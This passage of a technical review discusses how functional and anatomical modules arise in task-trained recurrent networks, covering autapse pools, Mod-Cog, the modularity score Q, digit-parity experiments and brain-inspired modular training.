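Without the ReLU, the rule input $r$ would not affect the unit's task variance. The variance of $s + r$ is 1 for every value of $r$, because adding a constant shifts both responses equally. A rule input can change a unit's task variance only if the activation function is steeper in some places than in others. ReLU is an extreme case, with a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs.

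The ability to switch units off can't be the whole reason why softplus networks form clusters and tanh networks mostly don't. Tanh is flat at both ends, so a rule input can quiet a single tanh unit nearly as well as a softplus unit. With the same numbers, changing the rule weight from +1 to −2 cuts the variance of a tanh unit from 0.232 to 0.014, a factor of 17, and that of a softplus unit from 0.514 to 0.018, a factor of 29.

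When "off", the softplus unit has an activity of 0.05 or 0.31, while the tanh unit has an activity between −0.76 and −1.00, close to its lower limit. The tanh unit no longer carries information about the stimulus, but its activity is still large in magnitude.

Driscoll and colleagues base their explanation on this difference. They suggest that a network keeps computations from interfering by giving them activity patterns at right angles to each other. Two patterns $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are at right angles if

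$$\sum_i a_i b_i = 0$$

If activity can't be negative, no term in this sum can be negative, so every term has to be zero. The two patterns then can't share any active units, so separate computations need separate units. If activity can be negative, two patterns can be at right angles and still use the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Driscoll and colleagues add that a penalty on high activity also contributes, because it reduces activity in units the task doesn't need. In the 2019 sweep by Yang and colleagues, however, the strength of that penalty mattered much less than the activation function.

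Driscoll and colleagues measured the effect as sparsity, the fraction of entries in their variance table that fall below 15% of a unit's maximum. The tables were sparse for networks with non-negative activation functions but not for tanh networks.

Saha and colleagues found the same contrast in 2026. In their softplus networks, 74% of the units were specialised for either Anti or DM 1, compared with 30% in their tanh networks. They also searched for a better way to divide the tanh units between the two tasks than sorting by fractional task variance, but the dissociation score rose only from 0.00 to 0.08. The sorting method alone therefore doesn't explain the weak result for single units.

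### Mod-Cog and the limits of the pool

If unconnected units can learn the 20-task battery, then the tasks don't require units to interact, and the battery is poorly suited to finding modules that depend on connections between units. A network trained on it may still develop interactions, such as the inhibition between groups in the networks of Yang and colleagues.

Khona and colleagues built Mod-Cog to close this gap. It adds two demands to the old tasks. In interval tasks, the network has to estimate a duration and use the estimate in its response. In sequence tasks, it has to produce a series of responses instead of one. The main version of the battery has 84 tasks, of which 20 are the originals, 24 are interval tasks and 40 are sequence tasks. Another 48 are possible, for a total of 132.

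Pools of autapses fail on this battery. Their performance stayed below 50% even when Khona and colleagues made the pool about six times as large, so a shortage of units is unlikely to be the cause. (Networks with local connections do much better, and a later section compares their learning speed with that of fully connected ones.)

The autapse equation suggests why sequences are hard. While the inputs are constant, the activity of a unit with a positive autapse and an activation function that never decreases can only move in one direction, either rising or falling towards a fixed point. A response that sweeps around the ring needs each output to rise and then fall. The readout can imitate this by subtracting a slow decay from a fast one, but it has to do so for every starting direction and every step of the sequence. Connected units can instead pass activity from one to the next.

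It is less obvious that unconnected units can't do interval tasks. A unit with a weight of 1 and a constant input can keep time, since its activity grows by the same amount at each step. The hard part is presumably combining the elapsed time with a remembered direction, because the timing unit can't send its value to the units that store the direction. The two signals are combined only in the readout, which just adds them.

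Later work treats Mod-Cog as a set of tasks that needs recurrent connections. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, wanted tasks on which removing connections would have a measurable effect. They chose eight Mod-Cog tasks that involve intervals and sequences over simpler ones such as Anti and DM 1, because they report that the simpler tasks either need no recurrence or become trivial in a network of 512 units.

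Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks are almost the opposite of the autapse pool. They have 261,632 connections between units but no autapses, so any memory has to run through other units. Each network learned one task. When Senthil and Chaudhuri removed even a small share of the recurrent weights at random, without retraining, performance fell to near chance.

Some of that collapse reflects a loss of total input. When Senthil and Chaudhuri again kept connections at random but strengthened the survivors to compensate, the networks retained 65% of their original performance on average as the share of weights removed ranged from 10% to 80%, compared with about 9% without the compensation. The random-removal result therefore shows that these networks rely heavily on recurrent input, but it is less informative about how much depends on which units connect to which. The failure of the autapse pools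 is better evidence that the tasks themselves need interaction, because those networks were trained without it, whereas the networks in the random-removal test learned with connections and then lost them.

### Modules before any training

The autapse pool shows that input weights can create functional groups even when there are no connections between units. *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2023) also examines what input weights do when ordinary recurrent connections are present.

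Tanner and colleagues define modules as groups of units whose activity rises and falls together. This criterion differs slightly from task variance, because units with opposite preferred directions can share a task-variance cluster while their activities are negatively correlated. They correlated the activity of every pair of units in networks of 100 units, then used an algorithm that searches for the division into groups with the highest modularity, $Q$, which here measures how far the correlations within groups exceed what a chance model predicts.

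Each network was trained on one of two tasks. In the first, the network receives two noisy signals at once and has to decide which has the higher mean. In the second, it receives a "go" or a "no-go" signal and has to report after a delay which one it was. Modules appeared in both cases, but they were already there before training, when all the weights were random.

The cause was asymmetry in the input weights. Some units happen to receive more from the first input and others more from the second, and some weights are positive while others are negative. Units with similar weights receive similar signals. Tanner and colleagues measured the similarity of two units' input weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

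$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}$$

A unit with weights of 1 and 0.2 from two inputs has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a unit whose weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and of 0.29 with a unit whose weights are 0.1 and 1.

When Tanner and colleagues sent random noise through the input weights alone, these cosines predicted the correlations between units almost perfectly ($r = 0.99$). A value close to 1 follows from algebra, because the correlation between two weighted sums of independent, equally variable inputs is exactly the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

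In a trained network, where recurrent connections have had time to reshape the activity, the cosines still predicted the correlations, but at $r = 0.51$, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Tanner and colleagues also applied the groups they had found in the input weights to the activity of the recurrent layer. This gave a $Q$ of 0.33, well above the values from 1,000 random reshufflings of the same groups. Input weights therefore clearly influence the modules of a connected network, although most of the variation comes from elsewhere.

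The recurrent connections also change what the modules represent. In the decision task, the input weights alone produce groups that follow the current value of each signal. With the recurrent connections, the groups follow the accumulated difference between the two signals, which the network needs for its choice.

The network uses this information. Tanner and colleagues deleted the output weights of one module and left its recurrent activity intact. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in trials where the first signal was the right answer, but stayed the same in the other trials. Deleting the output weights of a second module had the opposite effect.

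In a further test on 100 networks, they cut positive recurrent connections within groups defined by the input weights, starting with the strongest, and then drove one of the two inputs hard. Cuts within the group that favoured the first input weakened the network's response to that input but had little effect on its response to the second. The reverse held for the other group. So a group can form because of the input weights and still come to depend on connections among its own units, which can't happen in the autapse pool. Showing that a cluster comes from the inputs therefore doesn't show that it has no internal wiring.

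These networks are small and their tasks are simple, and Tanner and colleagues leave open whether networks without modules could solve the tasks as well. They found a similar relationship in brains, treating the thalamus as the input layer of the cortex. Cortical areas with more similar connections from the thalamus had more strongly correlated activity ($r = 0.5$ in mice and $0.26$ in humans).

### What untrained networks rule out

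Driscoll and colleagues seem to reply directly to the claim that clusters come from the inputs. Their networks, trained on 15 tasks, have a block structure in which task periods with similar computations use similar units. They asked whether this structure came from learning or would appear in any network that received the same inputs.

For each network, Driscoll and colleagues correlated the units' variances between every pair of task periods, which gave a table of how similar the periods were in that network. The tables from trained networks were more similar to one another than to those from untrained networks, and this held across different activation functions, architectures and initial weights. They concluded that the block structure came from learning the tasks and not from the design of the network or the structure of the inputs.

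This fits with the finding that modules exist before training, because the two studies looked for different things. Tanner and colleagues looked for any groups of correlated units within a single network. Random input weights produce such groups, but which units belong together, and for which inputs, is arbitrary. Driscoll and colleagues looked for a particular pattern of similarity among task periods that recurs across networks. An untrained network has random rule weights, so its activity during Delayed Anti should be no more similar to its activity during Anti than to its activity during a matching task, except where the stimuli happen to be similar.

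The control does rule out one version of the input explanation. If the blocks came only from the raw statistics of the inputs, such as which ring carries a stimulus and when it is on, untrained networks should show them just as strongly.

But "input structure" can also mean the input weights, which the network learns. Driscoll and colleagues trained $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ together with the recurrent weights, so their trained and untrained networks differ in both. Khona and colleagues' pool has no connections between units, yet it would probably pass the same test, because its blocks of similar rule weights also come from training. Comparing trained and untrained networks therefore can't show whether the learned structure is in the input weights, the recurrent connections or both.

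The autapse result shows that learned input weights are sufficient to produce task-variance clusters on the 20-task battery, but a fully connected network might produce similar clusters in other ways. For example, the Anti units that Yang and colleagues studied have both excitatory rule inputs and patterned recurrent connections. To separate the two contributions, a researcher could train one set of fully connected networks with the input weights fixed at random values and another with the recurrent weights fixed, then repeat Driscoll and colleagues' comparison on both.

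## Anatomical modules: strong coupling, closeness in space, and why neither guarantees a function

The pool of autapses has functional modules even though its units are not coupled to each other. Conversely, a group of units can be densely connected, or lie close together, and still have no function of its own. An anatomical module has two additional properties, strong coupling and closeness in space, but only coupling applies to an ordinary RNN because its units have no spatial positions.

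### Relabelling the units

The hidden units of an RNN are numbered, but the order is arbitrary. To renumber them, take a permutation matrix $\mathbf{P}$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and move all the weights along with their units:

$$\mathbf{W} \to \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{P}^\top, \quad \mathbf{W}_{\text{in}} \to \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}, \quad \mathbf{b} \to \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}, \quad \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}} \to \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^\top$$

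As *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out, the same permutation must apply to both the rows and the columns of the recurrent matrix. Each unit has one row for its incoming connections and one column for its outgoing ones.

The renumbered network behaves exactly like the old one. If the old state was $\mathbf{h}_t$, the new state is $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}_t$, and because $\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}$ is the identity matrix and $\phi$ treats every unit alike,

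$$\phi(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}_t) = \mathbf{P}\,\phi(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t) = \mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$$

The readout then gives $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$, which equals the original output. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proves it for RNNs with several layers.

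Suppose that four units stand in a row, that A and B excite each other with weight 1, and that C and D do the same. With the units in the order A, B, C, D, and then in the order A, C, B, D, the recurrent matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has two visible blocks and the second doesn't, but A is still coupled to B and C to D, so the coupling is equally modular and the modules have only changed position. If neighbours are one unit of length apart, the four connections have a total length of 4 in the first order and 8 in the second.

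The training error is the same for both orders, so ordinary training doesn't favour the compact one. A network with 400 hidden units has more than $10^{868}$ equivalent orders, and in almost all of them any modules are scattered. Liu and colleagues conclude from this permutation symmetry that nothing pushes fully connected networks to develop anatomical modularity. That is true of position but not of coupling, because relabelling the units doesn't change how strongly they are connected. For example, the Anti units that Yang and colleagues studied excite one another, although their network has no spatial layout.

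Spatial modules therefore require a position for every unit and a penalty on distance. Liu and colleagues penalized the size of each recurrent weight multiplied by the distance it spans. Penalizing size alone is not enough, because the sum of the weights' sizes is the same however the units are arranged.

A shuffling test supported this argument. Liu and colleagues compared each trained network with 10,000 versions in which they had moved the important units to random places. Units with similar functions were closer together than in the shuffled versions when the network was trained with the distance penalty, but not when it was trained with no penalty or with a penalty on weight size alone. Neither measure in this test uses the weights, so the test shows that these units are close in space but not that they are strongly coupled.

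Liu and colleagues expect that new inputs will be easy to route to a compact module, and that a strongly coupled module will provide a lasting structure for later tasks. The routing benefit is doubtful in their networks, because every input line can reach every hidden unit and the distance penalty applies only to recurrent weights. An input connection to a scattered module is therefore penalized no more than one to a compact module. If anatomical modules make these networks better at reuse, the reason is probably their strong coupling.

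### A score for coupling

The usual measure of structural modularity is $Q$, which scores a division of the units into groups. For a network whose connections are simply present or absent,

$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,k_j^{\text{in}}}{M}\right)\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $i$ connects to unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the total number of connections, and $k_i^{\text{out}}$ and $k_j^{\text{in}}$ count the outgoing connections of $i$ and the incoming connections of $j$. The last factor is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted fraction is the expected number of connections from $i$ to $j$ if the network were rewired at random while every unit kept its number of connections. So $Q$ is the share of connections that lie within groups, minus the share expected by chance.

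For two equal modules the formula becomes very short. Give each module $n$ units and all $n^2$ internal connections, and let a fraction $p$ of the $n^2$ possible connections run in each direction between the modules. There are $2n^2$ connections within modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so the share within modules is $1/(1+p)$. By chance it would be about one half. Therefore

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

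Béna and Goodman derive this result in the 2023 preprint of their study. For $p = 0.1$ it gives $0.9/2.2$, or about 0.41, and for $p = 0.01$ it gives $0.99/2.02$, or about 0.49. The maximum is 0.5. With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction:

| $p$ | Connections in each direction | Share within modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 67% | 0.17 |
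| 0.1 | about 62 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

Near its maximum, $Q$ changes little as more connections between modules are cut. Reducing them from 62 in each direction to one raises $Q$ by only 0.09, although the modules can then exchange far less information. $Q$ also depends on the fraction of possible connections between modules that are present, not on their number. At $p = 0.01$, two modules of 1,000 units have 10,000 connections in each direction, but their $Q$ is the same as that of two modules of 25 units, which have only six.

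Scores from different networks are not always comparable. With $g$ equal groups the maximum is $1 - 1/g$, so a score of 0.4 is close to the maximum for two groups (0.5) but less than half the maximum for ten (0.9). Comparisons also depend on whether the groups were fixed in advance or chosen to maximize the score. *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) distinguishes the score of one division from the maximum over all divisions, and a search for that maximum can find apparent modules even in a random graph.

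Autapses can also make $Q$ misleading. If $Q$ counts them, the autapse pool gets the highest possible score for any division into equal groups, since none of its connections crosses a boundary. Tomoda and colleagues leave autapses out of their scores because they want to measure interactions between different units.

### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

In January 2025, Béna and Goodman published in *Nature Communications* the most direct test of whether coupling produces function. Their networks have two modules of 25 units each, with every possible connection inside each module and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. In the main experiment, each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit and has its own readout. The readout with the largest single value determines the network's answer. The network runs for two to five time steps.

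The task is to report one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other if their parities differ. (The paper's formula and worked example assign the two cases in opposite ways, but Béna and Goodman trained the networks on both versions.) The modules can divide the work, with each recognising its own digit and passing the other module a single bit that indicates whether that digit is odd or even.

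Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify one of the digits from the activity of one module.
- Ablation: they trained a new readout to identify the digits from both modules, silenced one module, and measured how much accuracy fell for each digit.
- Correlation: they compared a module's activity in pairs of examples that shared one of the two digits. If the activity is unusually similar whenever the first digit is the same, the module is linked to the first digit.

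All three lead to a score in the same way. Let $\mathcal{M}(m,k)$ be the strength of the link between module $m$ and digit $k$, and $\mathcal{M}_0$ the value that would mean no link, which for probing is the chance accuracy of 0.1. Call the modules A and B, and the digits they receive $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,k) = \frac{\mathcal{M}(m,k)-\mathcal{M}_0}{1-\mathcal{M}_0}, \qquad F_m = \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,a) - \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,b), \qquad F = \frac{|F_A - F_B|}{2}$$

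Suppose a classifier can read digit $a$ from module A with 95% accuracy and digit $b$ with 60%. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.56, so $F_A$ is 0.39. If the two accuracies are reversed for module B, $F_B$ is −0.39 and the network's specialisation $F$ is 0.39. $F$ is 1 when specialisation is perfect and 0 when both modules carry full information about both digits.

These scores describe which digits a module carries information about. Even the ablation score depends on a new readout trained to identify digits, so it doesn't show what happens to the parity task when a module is removed. Yang and colleagues used lesions to test the effect of such a loss more directly.

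Even networks with a $Q$ above 0.4 were only weakly specialised on all three measures until $Q$ approached its maximum, when specialisation rose sharply. A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.11, or 69 connections in each direction. That is a lot of connections for sending one bit, the parity of a digit, and the task does not penalise a module for sending more. The rise looks sharp partly because of the scale, since the whole range from 69 connections down to one falls between a $Q$ of 0.4 and its maximum. Béna and Goodman note that the relationship is clearer when plotted against the logarithm of $p$.

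### What makes the modules specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the networks and their layout. They first made the two digits depend on each other by raising the probability that they were equal. When this dependence was strong, the modules didn't specialise, since each digit could largely be predicted from the other. The modules specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet instead of digits from a common set. So the structure of the inputs affects the function of a module even when its wiring is fixed in advance.

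Scarce resources had the opposite effect. Specialisation increased as the modules got smaller and as the number of connections between them fell. When each module had a separate input, the number of connections mattered more, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker overall and depended mainly on module size. It appeared at about the point where a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

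Shi and colleagues found something similar in October 2026 without building in any modules. They trained feedforward networks on five related calculations, penalised the size of the weights, and measured how concentrated each important weight's influence was on a single task. In the deepest of three hidden blocks, the median score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first block changed much less and still served several tasks. This supports the link between scarcity and specialisation, but weights that serve one task need not be strongly coupled to each other.

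Adding a bottleneck layer of five units between the modules and the readout also made Béna and Goodman's modules more specialised. In the preprint, they suggested that the bottleneck pushes the modules to discard irrelevant information. In the published version, they suggest instead that it limits what the output layer can compute, which leaves more of the computation to the modules. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

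With separate readouts, the networks often ended up with one module that made most of the decisions. Such a module needs information about both digits, so it gets a low specialisation score. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that a split between a module that decides and a module that supplies context is arguably a form of specialisation that their measures don't detect. When both modules fed a common readout, specialisation was consistently higher and no longer required such extreme limits on resources. The weak specialisation above a $Q$ of 0.4 comes from the version with separate readouts, so the threshold depends partly on that choice.

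### A fixed module whose function changes

All of these scores measure specialisation as a fixed property of a trained network. Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout. $Q$ stays constant during a trial because the connections don't change.

When the images were constant and the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. All the information about the digits was available from the start, so further exchange could add little. Béna and Goodman tested this explanation by mixing each image with parts of other randomly chosen images, using a new mixture at every step. Each step then added information about the digits, and in densely connected networks specialisation kept falling after the initial drop.

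In another version, both inputs began as pure noise and each digit appeared at a random time. Before either digit appeared, neither module was specialised. Once digit $a$ appeared, module A became specialised on it, and so did module B, whose own input was still noise. When digit $b$ followed, B switched to $b$ for a while, and then the specialisation of both modules declined. These changes happened faster when the modules had more connections between them.

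Module B therefore carried information first about one digit and then about the other, though its units and weights stayed the same. This weakens Liu and colleagues' contrast between functional modules, which depend on the inputs, and anatomical modules, which last. An anatomical module's wiring lasts, but what the module represents can depend on the inputs as much as it does in a functional module.

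The module's weights still define the same response to any given input and state, and a later task could use that response again, so it would be going too far to say that the module's computation changed. Béna and Goodman also didn't test whether the modules survive when the relationship between the digits changes after training. That experiment would test Liu and colleagues' claim more directly than either the time course or the comparison of networks trained on different digit pairs.

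### How far the digit task generalises

A single counterexample refutes the idea that structural modularity guarantees a function, and the digit task is a good place to look for one because it divides so neatly between two modules. But one counterexample can't establish how often structure and function fail to match in other networks, or what value of $Q$ is enough in them.

Béna and Goodman also fixed the wiring between modules before training, so they didn't test whether anatomical and functional modules align when wiring and function develop together, as they can under a distance penalty. They looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed functional groups that cut across both. Their caveats include these narrow measures, the small networks, the single learning method and the reliance on $Q$. They also didn't test whether the modules could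 be recombined for a new task.

Some evidence comes from a larger problem. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained feedforward networks to sort photographs into 100 classes and divided a layer of 512 units into four blocks. One group of networks had no pressure toward modules, and a second had a penalty that concentrated the weights within blocks. In a third group, the blocks competed, and only the block that responded most strongly to an image could pass its activity on. An extra training term in this group favoured clear choices between blocks and even use of all four.

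Rossigneux and Haroun first measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active block, which is 0 if the two are independent and at most 1.39 with four blocks. Clustering the weights barely raised it, from 0.036 in the plain networks to 0.049, while the networks with competition reached 0.649.

Lesions gave a different result. The researchers assigned each class to the block that its images activated most often. They then silenced each block and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes assigned to it with the loss on all the others. A larger gap means a more selective effect.

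| Training | Gap, second hidden layer | Gap, third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Clustered weights | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competition | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

Clustering roughly doubled the gap in both layers, and in the second layer it did better than competition. Rossigneux and Haroun object that the clustered networks divided the classes very unevenly, so that fewer than three of the four blocks effectively had classes of their own. Even so, the lesions suggest that clustered weights can have some functional effect. The mutual-information score also favours the competitive networks, because their training directly encourages clear and balanced choices of block. Béna and Goodman's three measures agreed in the digit networks, but such agreement evidently can't be assumed elsewhere.

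### Four combinations of function and structure

Functional structure can also be only weakly detectable in the recurrent weights of a network whose units do interact. Tomoda and colleagues trained gated networks (GRUs) to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. They divided the units into two fixed halves and added a training term that reduced the mutual information between the halves. They then calculated $Q$ twice, once from the correlations between units' activity and once from the sizes of the recurrent weights.

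With an additional penalty on large weights, $Q$ was 0.375 for activity and 0.088 for weights. Without that penalty, it was 0.380 for activity but only 0.013 for weights. The halves kept their separate functions while the structural division almost disappeared. (The score for weights covers only one of the GRU's recurrent matrices, so some structure could remain in the connections that control the gates.)

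When Tomoda and colleagues left out the mutual-information term, $Q$ for the weights was about zero, but those networks could still have had modules. Without the term, nothing distinguished one half from the other, so by permutation symmetry the members of any module would be spread over both halves, and a score for the halves would not detect it. Béna and Goodman's fully connected network is a better example of a network with neither property, because its two halves receive different digits, which gives a reason to look for a division there.

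| | Weak structural modularity | Strong structural modularity |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear functional modules** | The autapse pool of Khona and colleagues; the GRUs of Tomoda and colleagues without a penalty on large weights | The networks that Liu and colleagues trained with a cost on distance |
| **Weak or no functional modules** | The digit network of Béna and Goodman with $p = 1$ and $Q = 0$ | The digit network of Béna and Goodman with $p = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.41$ |

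## Training methods that produce functional and anatomical modules together

The distance penalty that Liu and colleagues used is part of a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced the method earlier the same year for a different purpose, to produce feedforward networks whose parts a person could pick out by eye in a drawing of the weights. Besides penalising long connections, BIMT occasionally swaps the positions of two units.

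### The loss

For an RNN, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\|\mathbf{W}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{b}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{c}\|_1 + A\,\|\mathbf{D}\odot\mathbf{W}\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the error on the tasks. $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of all entries, so the next five terms are an L1 penalty on the weights and biases. In the last term, $\mathbf{D}$ holds the distance between every pair of hidden units, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and setting $A = 0$ gives training with just the L1 penalty.

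The 400 hidden units sit on a 20 by 20 grid, with the unit in row $i$ and column $j$ at the point $(i/20, j/20)$. The distance from there to the unit in row $m$ and column $n$ counts steps along the grid:

$$d = \frac{|i-m| + |j-n|}{20}$$

(The formula in the paper divides by $20^2$, which doesn't fit these coordinates. It would also put the two farthest units only 0.095 apart, whereas Liu and colleagues report connections at distances around 0.6.)

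Each recurrent weight $w$ appears in two of the terms, so it adds $\lambda(1 + A d)|w|$ to the loss. The main network uses $A = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

| Connection | Distance | Penalty per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|
| From a unit to itself (autapse) | 0 | $1\lambda$ |
| Between adjacent units | 0.05 | $1.05\lambda$ |
| Between units 12 steps apart | 0.6 | $1.6\lambda$ |
| Between opposite corners | 1.9 | $2.9\lambda$ |

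The longest possible connection costs less than three times as much as the shortest, so the penalty doesn't forbid long connections. It raises the standard that they have to meet. Once training has settled, every recurrent weight that is not zero satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{pred}}}{\partial w}\right| = \lambda(1 + A d)$$

The left side is the rate at which the task error would change with the weight. An L1 penalty pulls small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so a connection shrinks to zero if its effect on the task error is too small to offset the penalty. To remain, a connection across the grid must affect the task error more than one between neighbours.

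Autapses, which connect a unit to itself, incur the smallest wiring penalty of any recurrent connection. This is a problem for the 20-task battery, because a pool of units with no recurrent connections except autapses can learn it.

### Swapping units

Suppose that units a, b and c stand at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. A weight of 2 joins a and c, and a weight of 0.1 joins a and b. The distance cost is

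$$2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 2.05$$

Now let b and c trade places, each taking all its weights along. The strong connection spans 0.5 and the weak one spans 1, so the cost is

$$2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.1$$

The L1 cost is 2.1 both before and after. The network still computes the same function, because a swap only relabels two units.

Gradient descent would have trouble finding this improvement. It would have to weaken the connection to c, build an equally strong one to b, and exchange the two units' other weights. The task error would probably rise during these changes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark found that networks trained without swaps can get stuck with long connections.

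There are too many possible orders to try them all, so BIMT tries to move only the $k$ most important units, which are those with the largest sum of absolute incoming and outgoing weights. For each one, it finds the unit in the same layer whose exchange would most reduce the penalty on long connections, and swaps the two if the penalty would fall. In their feedforward experiments, Liu, Gan and Tegmark set $k$ to 6 or 30 and ran the search every 200 training steps.

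Liu, Gan and Tegmark also tested what each part of the method contributes, using a small network that had to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. The full method gave the simplest wiring, with two parallel modules. Its test error was lower than with L1 alone and slightly higher than with no penalty. When they then deleted the smallest weights, the network trained with L1 and the distance term held up as well as the one trained with the full method. This suggests that, at least on this problem, swaps simplified the wiring but didn't make the network easier to compress.

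### Visible parts in feedforward networks

Some networks trained with BIMT have structures that match the problem very well. One network, trained to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$ from the same four inputs, split into two separate parts, one for each formula.

A network trained on addition modulo 59 developed three modules. Removing one of them cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one was removed. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but if the modules were interchangeable, losing one should reduce accuracy much less, so each module probably supplies something the other two lack. It isn't obvious that any one of them would be useful for another task on its own.

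The exact wiring was also sensitive to the starting weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to them noticeably changed the connections between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed where they were.

With the penalty, classification accuracy stayed at 100% on three small problems and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. Error on the three formula-fitting problems grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, but remained small in absolute terms. Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe all of these as toy problems and leave open whether the method works at larger scales.

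### The RNN with a map

After training on the 20-task battery with BIMT, about 100 of the 400 hidden units were still important, which Liu and colleagues define as having task variances that add up to more than 0.001. These units were in the middle of the grid, and the units at the edges were no longer important.

Liu and colleagues then grouped the important units by normalised task variance, as Yang and colleagues had done. When they coloured the grid by group, the groups formed patches. Recurrent weights weakened quickly with distance, apart from a second peak near a distance of 0.6, which Liu and colleagues think comes from connections between modules.

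The shuffling test described earlier, in which only the BIMT network differed from its shuffled versions, used two measures of these patches. One is the share of isolated units, which have no member of their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours. The other is the average cluster size, which presumably means spatial extent, because shuffling can't change how many units a cluster has. Both measures are lower when similar units lie together.

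Liu and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the units among the positions that important units already occupied or over the whole grid, and how much the test proves depends partly on which they did. If ten clusters of ten units each were mixed at random in a compact block of 100 units, a unit away from the edge would have about a 45% chance of being isolated. If the same units were scattered over all 400 positions, the chance would be about 83%. A shuffle over the whole grid would therefore make the BIMT network score better just because its important units gather in the middle. The coloured map has clear areas in which every unit belongs to the same cluster, which suggests that the patches are real, but that is a judgement by eye.

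The test doesn't cover coupling, but the patches are some indirect evidence for it. If a network had only autapses, every arrangement of its units would have a distance penalty of zero, so BIMT would not favor any of them. The patches therefore suggest that connections between different units brought similar units together. But those connections may not run between the similar units themselves. Two units that both connect strongly to a third will end up near it, and so near each other, even if they aren't connected to each other. One could settle this by calculating the modularity score $Q$ from the recurrent weights, with the functional clusters as the groups.

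### Is it better than plain L1?

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write that BIMT performs better than L1 or no penalty by balancing accuracy against sparsity. They varied the settings and plotted task error against two measures of sparsity, the number of active units and the total length of the active connections. On the 20-task battery, with the units on a two-dimensional grid, BIMT gave the better trade-off on both measures. The result for active units is more informative, because BIMT was almost certain to do better on length, which it penalises and L1 ignores.

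BIMT didn't keep this advantage in the other two experiments, which arranged the hidden units in a single row instead of a grid. Its trade-off was only similar to that of L1, both on the same 20 tasks and on the 84 harder tasks of Mod-Cog. Changing the layout was enough to remove the advantage on the 20 tasks, so the difficulty of Mod-Cog may not be the reason it was absent there. Liu and colleagues don't report a two-dimensional network for Mod-Cog.

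The spatial clustering did carry over to both experiments, where the BIMT networks differed clearly from shuffled versions of themselves. Mod-Cog is the more important case, because networks can't solve it with autapses alone. So BIMT can arrange functional modules in space without losing accuracy or sparsity compared with L1. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one in the abstract.

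Liu and colleagues did not test reuse in these experiments. They never gave a trained network a new task or changed the correlations among its inputs to see which modules would remain. They say that anatomical modules are a robust substrate for future tasks and give this as a reason for building such networks, but none of their results tests the claim directly.

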